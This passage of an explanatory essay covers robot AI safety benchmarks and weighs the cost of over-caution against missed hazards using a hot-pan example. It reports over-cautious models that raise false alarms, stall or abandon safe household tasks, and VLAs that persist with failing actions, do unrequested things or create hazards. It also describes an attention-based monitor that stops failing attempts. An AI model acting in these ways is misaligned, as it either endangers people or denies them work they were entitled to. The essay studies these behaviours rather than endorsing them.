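It also stops after the model's first answer. In 287 failures, GPT-5.4 planned to look around for an object it could not see and then pick it up. Looking around is often sensible in a home, as long as the robot stops if it can't find the object. A single image cannot show whether it would stop, or whether a model that asks a question uses the answer properly. Gemini Robotics ER 2 has replaced the robotics model that Yeke and colleagues tested, so their 16.5% figure does not describe Google's current planner.

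### Testing the planner as a supervisor

Google released ER 2 in July 2026 with a new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which addresses some of these gaps. In this test, the planner supervises the VLA that moves the robot. A developer can set up the VLA as a tool that the planner calls. The planner can then decline to act by not calling the VLA, so the arm does not move.

Google DeepMind's *Evals*, a page that describes the company's tests, lists four abilities that ASIMOV-Agentic measures:

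1. The planner should refuse tasks that break the robot's operating limits.
2. It should intervene in an emergency, for example by triggering a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close.
3. It should keep the VLA from attempting tasks that are impossible, or unfamiliar enough that confidence is low.
4. It should ask a person for help when an instruction is ambiguous or something about the scene is uncertain.

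The third ability would not help much with a hot pan, because handing over a pan is possible and familiar, and a VLA may assign high confidence to the task. The fourth is more relevant, since the pan's temperature is an uncertain fact about the scene. A proper test of it would have to include objects that look safe in every image but might be dangerous. The short public description does not mention heat, voltage or any other hidden property.

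*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) also says the test measures whether the planner predicts that a task is possible and asks a human to intervene when it is uncertain. The launch posts do not give ASIMOV-Agentic scores, and the model card refers readers to a separate safety technical report for these evaluations. The claim that ER 2 is Google's safest robotics model is based on other tests, which cover physical constraints and nearby people.

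Google DeepMind also tells users in its model card not to rely on its robotics models for safety-critical work, including in any area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. A kitchen with hot pans and bare wires could well be such an area.

Even a good score on one safety test may be a poor guide to performance on another. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four tests and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement. W was 0.10, which is no more agreement than chance could produce. The four tests covered risks such as deliberate misuse and malicious instructions hidden in data, so the result does not directly concern robots. It is still a reason not to assume that Gemini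 2.5 Flash, which abstained most often when a sense was missing, would also be the most careful with a pan that might be hot.

### When the model that moves the arm cannot decline

A planner can write "I can't tell whether this is hot". Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) output only movements, so they can't decline in words. They could stay still, but the demonstrations they learn from usually show the robot carrying out every instruction.

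In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested what eight VLAs do when an instruction no longer makes sense. They altered tasks from LIBERO, the simulator that Zollo and Zemel used in their calibration tests. Some of the altered instructions contradicted themselves, and others named an absent object, described a false spatial relation or asked for something physically impossible. They ran each of the 1,413 altered tasks with and without an added prompt telling the model to check the task's premises and hold back if there was a conflict.

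Each model also attempted the original task from the same starting position. False premises reduced the models' completion rate for the original goal by at least 17.3 percentage points, and by 56.2 points for OpenVLA. This drop alone doesn't show caution, because a robot can fail either by declining to act or by trying and making a mistake.

To tell these apart, Hou and colleagues took the cases in which a model completed the original task but failed the altered one, and compared its movements in the two. One measure was the ratio of how far the gripper moved towards the original object after the change to how far it normally moved. If it normally gets 40 cm closer and gets 30 cm closer after the change, the ratio is 0.75. They also compared the arm's path and the size of its movements.

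The models often kept approaching the original object, and their movements were nearly the usual size. Over the first 20 actions, the average similarity to the normal path was above 0.65 for every model. Hou and colleagues call this pattern "failed persistence". This pattern matters for hazards because an arm that reaches for a pan of hot oil and fumbles it may spill the oil, but a test that measured only task completion would just record the task as not completed.

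Prompting was much less effective here than in RoboAbstention. Telling the VLAs to check premises did not consistently make them hold back, and some did worse on valid tasks with this instruction. A language model that plans in words can follow a written instruction about when to abstain, but a VLA may not have been trained to connect such an instruction with keeping still.

In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem by generating instructions systematically. They combined the objects in one simulated kitchen scene with action templates such as "put … on …". From the 234 possible instructions, they chose 90 that still covered every pairing of action and object, action and destination, and object and destination. They then removed three that the models had been trained on, leaving 87.

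A language model labelled 24 of the instructions as feasible, 62 as infeasible and one as hazardous, and people reviewed the labels. None of the four VLAs completed any of the 24 feasible tasks, although they succeeded in 48% to 92% of trials when the researchers reworded familiar instructions. Reviewers described OpenVLA's behaviour in detail, and some runs fall into more than one column:

| Type of instruction | Number | Did a task from training | Handled an object not named | Created a hazard | Froze or stayed idle |
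|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 24 | 17 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Infeasible | 62 | 26 | 33 | 9 | 6 |
| Hazardous | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

OpenVLA froze or stayed idle in only 12 of the 87 runs, and created a hazard in 13. More often, it did something nobody had asked for. A planner therefore cannot pass on a doubtful instruction and rely on the VLA to do nothing if the instruction is impossible. The test included only one hazardous instruction, so it shows almost nothing about whether VLAs would refuse dangerous requests.

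Darwish and colleagues also built a monitor to stop failing attempts. It tracks how much of the VLA's attention is on the objects in the instruction, other objects and the gripper, and compares the pattern with that of a successful run, allowing for differences in speed. It stops the robot if the patterns differ for long enough. Across the four models, it stopped 87% to 100% of failed attempts and 3% to 5% of successful ones. The median stopping time was between 5 and 12 seconds, in attempts that could last 20 seconds.

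A monitor like this could limit the damage from failed persistence, but it would probably not detect a hot pan, because during a smooth handover the VLA attends to the pan, the person and the gripper in the usual way, whatever the pan's temperature. Even when the monitor detects a problem, the robot may have picked up the pan in the several seconds that detection takes, and it would then have to put the pan down safely.

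Developers can also let a VLA respond in words. Hou and colleagues cite work by Hsieh and colleagues, who trained one to detect false premises and to ask for clarification or offer a correction before moving. This could help when someone asks for an object that is not there, but it would not reveal the temperature of a pan. For hidden properties, the planner or a separate checker has to withhold the instruction until it receives a reading or an answer.

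## What does too much caution cost?

Waiting for a reading or an answer before carrying out an instruction has drawbacks. If a robot declines to fetch a pan, the person has to fetch it. If it guards, checks or asks, the task takes longer or someone has to stop what they are doing. Even an automatic safeguard takes time. The larger of the two models in *EMBGuard* takes about 0.72 seconds to check each proposed action, which adds about 14 seconds to a 20-step chore.

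Too much caution can also cause injuries. An owner who is tired of false alarms may switch the safeguard off, and the robot then has no protection when a pan really is hot. A robot may also light the hob, begin to doubt whether the pan's handle is safe to hold, and freeze with the hob still on. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 161 simulated household tasks with 388 safety risks. About three-quarters of the risks require the robot to do something after a risky step, such as turning the stove off after cooking, and a robot that stops halfway may not do it.

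Precautions are excessive only when they cost more than the harm they can be expected to prevent.

### A thousand pans

Suppose a robot has to hand over 1,000 identical-looking pans, 10 of which are hot, and applies the same rule to every pan. The penalties are those from the pan example: 2 for guarding, 0.5 for a thermometer reading, 1 for a question and 100 for a burn. In the last column, the penalty for a burn is 1,000.

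| Rule | Burns | Cold pans put on a trivet | Total loss if a burn is 100 | Total loss if a burn is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Always guard | 0 | 990 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Always ask | 0.2 | about 20 | about 1,079 | about 1,259 |
| Always check | 0.5 | 99 | **767** | **about 1,217** |

If a burn counts as 100, always guarding is over-cautious because it prevents burns totalling 1,000 but adds a burden of 2,000. A robot that took no precautions would do better. Always asking is also slightly worse than always acting, although it leads to only one burn in 5,000 pans. Checking is best, but most of its total of 767 still comes from caution. Readings account for 500 and putting cold pans on trivets for 198, while burns account for only 50.

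More serious harm does not automatically justify the most cautious response. If a burn counts as 1,000, always acting becomes by far the worst rule, but checking is still better than guarding because it prevents 95% of the burns with a tenth of the unnecessary trivets.

The ranking of the rules depends on the invented figures. With a burn counted as a loss of 100, raising the loss for each reading from 0.5 to 0.75 would bring the total for checking to 1,017, so always acting would be best. If the loss for guarding were 0.5 instead of 2, always guarding would be best, with a total of 500. If only one pan in 1,000 were hot, always acting would lose 100 and checking would lose about 707. A developer therefore has to measure how often pans are hot and how much each precaution bothers people before choosing a rule.

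The robot can do better still if it can tell where the danger is likely to be, because it can then use its most demanding precautions where they prevent the most harm. Suppose 100 of the pans are on or near a hob, and nine of the ten hot pans are among them. If a burn counts as a loss of 100, the robot should check those 100 pans and hand over the other 900 normally, which reduces the total loss from 767 to about 230. If a burn counts as 1,000, it should guard the 100 and check the other 900, which reduces the total from 1,217 to about 882.

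### Counting misses and false alarms together

A test of caution has to include cases where the robot should go ahead. RoboAbstention has none, so the large gains it reports from better prompts may come with an unmeasured rise in needless refusals.

Suppose two robots each score 90% on a test made up only of instructions they should decline. A robot that declined everything would score 100%. The first robot also refuses 2% of ordinary requests, and the second refuses 60%. In a home where people make 200 requests a day, two of which a robot should decline, the first would wrongly refuse about four requests a day and the second about 119.

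*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error. It gave nine language models 500 safe and 500 unsafe household actions, each with a written description of the scene, and asked whether each action was safe. For example, wiping a stove burner is safe if the burner is cold and unsafe if it is hot.

The last two columns of the table apply the pan penalties to these error rates, for 1,000 actions of which 10 are unsafe. This assumes the robot guards whenever the model gives a warning.

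| Model | Misses | False alarms | Total loss if an injury is 100 | Total loss if an injury is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 0.8% | 22.7% | 477 | **549** |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.6% | 16.0% | 362 | 596 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.2% | 6.6% | **231** | 969 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 10.4% | 438 | 2,382 |

Qwen3-32B had the highest accuracy on the test, 92.6%, and would be the best choice if an injury counted as 100. Gemini-3-pro would be better if an injury counted as more than about 430. Neither accuracy nor the miss rate alone is enough to choose between them.

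Half of the actions in the test were unsafe, so false alarms made up a smaller share of warnings than they would at home. If 10 in 1,000 actions at home were unsafe, Gemini-3-pro would give an owner about 225 false alarms and 10 correct warnings.

Farag and colleagues also rated the severity of each hazard. The models generally did well on the most severe hazards but missed more in the next category, such as turning on a microwave with a sponge inside. A model can therefore give many false alarms without being especially careful about serious harm.

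### Risk and the share of tasks attempted

A single pair of error rates describes a robot at only one level of caution. To compare robots at every level, a developer can use a *risk–coverage curve*. *Coverage* is the share of tasks the robot attempts, and *risk* is the share of those attempts that cause harm. The robot ranks the tasks by estimated danger and attempts the safest first.

The 1,000 pans from the calibration example, of which 75 were hot, give this curve:

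| Pans the robot hands over | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Those it rated 0.5% | 80% | 5.0% |
| Those it rated 0.5% or 10% | 95% | 5.8% |
| All of them | 100% | 7.5% |

By holding back the 20% of pans it considers most dangerous, the robot reduces the risk per handover by a third. If it held back pans at random, the risk would stay at about 7.5% however many it held back. The same is true if all the pans look alike to the robot. It can then halve the number of burns only by handing over half as many pans. To reduce the risk per handover, it needs new information, such as a temperature reading or an answer to a question.

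A robot that always declines makes no attempts, so it has no risk figure and gets no credit under this measure for avoiding harm. A robot whose curve is below another's at every level of coverage is better at telling safe tasks from dangerous ones. If the curves cross, which robot is better depends on how many tasks the household needs done.

The curve also counts a declined request to turn off a hob the same as a declined request for a pan, and it leaves out guarded actions. Like AUROC, it uses only the order of the estimates, so a robot with a good curve can still hand over too many pans if its threshold is wrong. Developers should therefore also report the total loss and the penalties they used.

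### Scenes that differ in one respect

A robot that refuses a dangerous task may have recognised the danger, or it may simply refuse most tasks. Researchers can tell which by testing it on matched scenes that differ only in the fact that makes the action dangerous.

*EMBGuard* includes a test with 329 real scenes that pairs risky situations with similar safe ones. In one example, watering a plant is dangerous because there is a power strip below it. In one safe version the power strip is gone, and in another the robot moves the power strip instead of watering the plant. Gemini-2.5-Pro, now an old model, wrongly flagged 83.3% of the safe scenes as risky. It still had the highest accuracy of the models tested, at 58.4%. On a smaller sample with equal numbers of safe and risky scenes, people were right 85.6% of the time and GPT-5.1 was right 55.5% of the time.

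The researchers trained two small models to give fewer false alarms. On the balanced sample, both were right 50.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A model can reduce its false alarms by giving fewer warnings, so a lower rate is an improvement only if the model does not miss more real dangers.

A warning also has to identify the danger correctly. When the researchers gave planners the right hazard and the right type of risk, the planners chose a suitable precaution 90.4% of the time. When both were wrong, the figure was 28.4%. A robot that mistakes a burn risk for a slipping risk might dry the floor but still hand someone a hot pan.

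*HazardArena* also pairs safe and unsafe versions of a task and reports results for both. A robot might place a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a cooktop in the unsafe one, with similar movements. The researchers first trained VLAs on safe tasks only, then trained versions that also learned from examples of refusal, in which the arm approaches the object and returns to its starting position.

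| Model and setting | Training | Safe tasks completed | Dangerous tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, simulation | Safe tasks only | 25% | 22% |
| VLA-Adapter, simulation | With refusals | 26% | 1% |
| π0, simulation | Safe tasks only | 36% | 33% |
| π0, simulation | With refusals | 36% | 4% |
| π0, real arm | Safe tasks only | 46.0% | 39.6% |
| π0, real arm | With refusals | 47.4% | 0.4% |

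Refusal training nearly eliminated the dangerous actions without reducing the average number of safe tasks completed. The effect on safe tasks varied. On the real arm, completion of the safe handover tasks fell from 89% to 83%, while completion of the safe version of a cigarette-disposal task rose from 37% to 55%. These arms failed more than half of their safe tasks even before refusal training, so the results do not show how much caution would reduce a more capable robot's completion of safe tasks.

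The researchers also tried leaving the VLA unchanged and having a VLM hold the arm still whenever it judged a task unsafe. The VLM caught every fire hazard but also stopped a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. In the property-damage category, it stopped no safe tasks but caught none of the hazards.

In *ResponsibleRobotBench*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) had five VLMs plan simulated tasks with and without a hazard. With no power strip near the plant and a handle that was easy to grasp, all five watered it safely in every trial. With a power strip nearby, their rates of safe success ranged from 0% to 73%. GPT-4o mini scored 0% because it watered the plant unsafely in every trial.

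In the hazard-free tasks, a false alarm also did not always lead to over-caution. GPT-4o first predicted a fire hazard in 88 of 100 trials of lighting a candle with no hazard nearby, but it lit the candle every time and never asked for help. A test should therefore record both whether a warning was correct and what the robot did after it.

### What matched scenes would show about a hidden property

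In all these pairs, the safe and unsafe versions differ in something the model can see or read. Refusal training in *HazardArena* worked least well when the two versions were hard to tell apart, and a hot pan can look identical to a cold one.

Suppose a robot with only an ordinary camera guards a share *q* of the pans that look like this one. It then guards a share q of the cold pans, which are false alarms, and fails to guard a share 1 − q of the hot ones, which are misses. The two rates add up to

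q + (1 − q) = 100%,

whatever the value of q. Training and prompts can change q, but every reduction in misses causes an equal increase in false alarms. For the thermometer in the pan example, the total is only 15%, so using it can reduce both.

This sum is a useful check on a test. If a robot with no thermometer and nobody to ask had a total well below 100% on matched hot and cold pans, the scenes would contain a clue, such as steam. Tsai and colleagues propose a handover test with glasses at different temperatures and a realistic sensor. Their test would avoid this problem, and could measure whether the robot used the sensor when it needed to and acted normally after a reading showed the glass was cool.

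None of the tests in this section does this. The table shows what each one reveals about the danger.

| Test | What the model can know |
|---|---|
| CAPSafe | A written description gives all the relevant properties, such as temperature |
| EMBGuard | The image shows the hazard |
| HazardArena | The hazard follows from the instruction and the visible objects |
| ResponsibleRobotBench | The model gets images or a list of objects, and later feedback on whether the scene is safe |
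| IS-Bench | The images show most hazards, but some appear only after the robot opens something |

CAPSafe does not test uncertainty, because the model never has to find out whether a burner is hot. Farag and colleagues chose this design to study reasoning separately from perception. IS-Bench comes closest to testing uncertainty, since a robot may have to open a cabinet before it can see that a plate is dirty. Unlike the dirt, however, a pan's temperature would not be visible once the robot looked.

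### What happens when models think harder about safety

IS-Bench measured how many tasks models still completed when prompted to pay more attention to safety. Lu and colleagues tested 16 VLMs with three prompts. The first reminded the model to consider hazards, the second told it to list the risks before planning, and the third stated the exact safety conditions for the task. Each cell of the table gives the share of tasks the model completed, followed by the share it completed safely.

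| Model | General reminder | List the risks first | Exact conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% / 33.8% | 53.8% / 33.8% | 76.3% / 67.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.5% / 22.5% | 22.5% / 13.8% | 30.0% / 15.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.8% / 42.5% | 75.0% / 52.5% | 66.2% / 58.8% |

Lu and colleagues report that listing the risks first raised the share of safety conditions the models met by an average of 9.3 percentage points, but lowered the share of tasks they completed by 9.4 points. A simple average across the 16 models in their results gives a drop in completion of 12.2 points. On that same average, the share of tasks completed safely hardly changed, going from 21.6% to 21.3%.

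GPT-4o did much better when the prompt stated the exact conditions, so not knowing which dangers mattered caused much of its trouble. A prompt can state a hidden property, such as a pan's temperature, only if someone has already measured it.

The share of conditions met can be misleading because it counts only conditions that the robot's own actions trigger. When the prompt included the exact conditions, Qwen2.5-VL-32B met 100% of those that applied before a risky step, but it completed only 1.8% of its tasks, so it probably reached very few risky steps.

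CAPSafe had a similar result with newer models. Farag and colleagues gave them 243 longer tasks, with an average of 12 possible hazards each, and then asked them to review their plans for danger. All nine models completed fewer tasks after this review, and only four completed more tasks safely. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of safe completion rose from 53.5% to 63.8%, while GPT-5-mini's fell from 53.1% to 48.1%.

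Adding examples to the prompt reduces task completion less than adding reviews does. All nine models completed more tasks safely when the example plans dealt with hazards than when they were ordinary plans. Gemini-3-pro's safe completion rose from 35.8% to 58.0%, while its overall completion stayed at about 93%. The examples showed the models what to do about a danger, such as washing a dirty plate or taking a clean one, so they were less likely to abandon the task.

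Detailed safety advice can make a robot less likely to finish its task. ResponsibleRobotBench added warnings to four hazardous tasks that the robot could complete safely, for example by telling it to move the flour away before lighting a candle. With the warnings, three models ended more trials in a safe state. The share of trials completed safely rose by 28 percentage points for Qwen 7B and 3 points for Qwen 72B, but fell by 38 points for GPT-4o, which left 52% of trials safe but unfinished, up from 7%.

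The same paper shows how much a verdict on asking for help can depend on the penalties chosen. Zhang and colleagues set a penalty of 100 for an ordinary action, 10,000 for a request for help and 10,000 for any trial that ends unsafely or unfinished. On two hazardous tasks near people, GPT-4o succeeded safely in 88% of trials when it could ask for help and in none when it could not. Its average penalty was nevertheless higher when it could ask, at 10,750 compared with 10,200. A request for help is penalised as heavily as an injury in this scheme, but only a hundredth as heavily in the pan example.

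### Should early household robots accept many false alarms?

One view is that robots should be extra cautious, because missing a hazard does much more harm than a false alarm. Nobody has tested a new robot's estimates, so extra caution also protects people from errors the manufacturer does not yet know about. If the robot also measures the pans' temperatures accurately, it collects the evidence that would let it be less cautious later.

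Test results give this view some support. Of the four models CAPSafe compared, the one with the most false alarms would cause the least total loss if an injury counted as 1,000. In *HazardArena*'s tests on a real robot arm, a model trained only on safe tasks carried out dangerous instructions almost as often as safe ones, so developers cannot assume that ordinary training makes a robot careful enough.

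The opposing view is that unhelpful caution makes people less safe because they work around it. Someone whose smoke alarm goes off whenever they make toast may take out the battery, leaving the alarm unable to warn them of a fire. The owner of an over-cautious robot might switch off its safeguards, tell it every pan is cold, or fetch the pans themselves. If the robot asks too many questions, people may also start answering without thinking.

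The robot tests support only the first part of this argument. They show that models can give many false alarms and leave safe tasks unfinished, but none of them included an owner who could switch a safeguard off. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out what human users do. We also cannot infer from the smoke alarm analogy how many false alarms a robot owner would tolerate.

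In the 1,000-pan example, a robot that guards every pan causes more burns than one that checks every pan if more than 5% of its owners switch the safeguard off. The guarding robot causes no burns while its safeguard is on, but it hands over every pan normally once the safeguard is off. If a share *d* of owners switch it off, the robot causes an average of 10*d* burns per 1,000 pans. The checking robot causes 0.5 if nobody switches its checks off, so the two are equal when *d* is 5%.

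Some owners would switch off the checks too. If a share *e* of them do, the checking robot causes 0.5(1 − e) + 10e burns, and guarding is safer only when

d < 0.05 + 0.95e.

For example, if 10% of owners switch off the checks, guarding is safer only if fewer than 14.5% switch off the guarding. The guarding robot puts 990 cold pans on trivets and the checking robot 99, so more owners would plausibly switch off the guarding. Manufacturers could find out by recording how often owners switch off each feature, and why.

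Much of the disagreement comes from treating all false alarms alike. If a robot wrongly judges a pan to be hot and puts it on a trivet, the penalty is 2 and the person still gets the pan, whereas if it refuses to bring the pan, the penalty is 5 and the person gets nothing. Early robots can reasonably accept many false alarms that only add a precaution, especially while their estimates are untested. They should refuse far less often, and only when they have no safe way to do the task, as with a loose wire that may be live.

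If one switch controls all the safeguards, an owner annoyed by the robot's use of trivets can stop it only by also turning off the protection against live wires and unmarked bottles. A manufacturer could instead let the owner relax only the rule for pans, and have the robot apply the full rule again when a child or a guest is in the kitchen.
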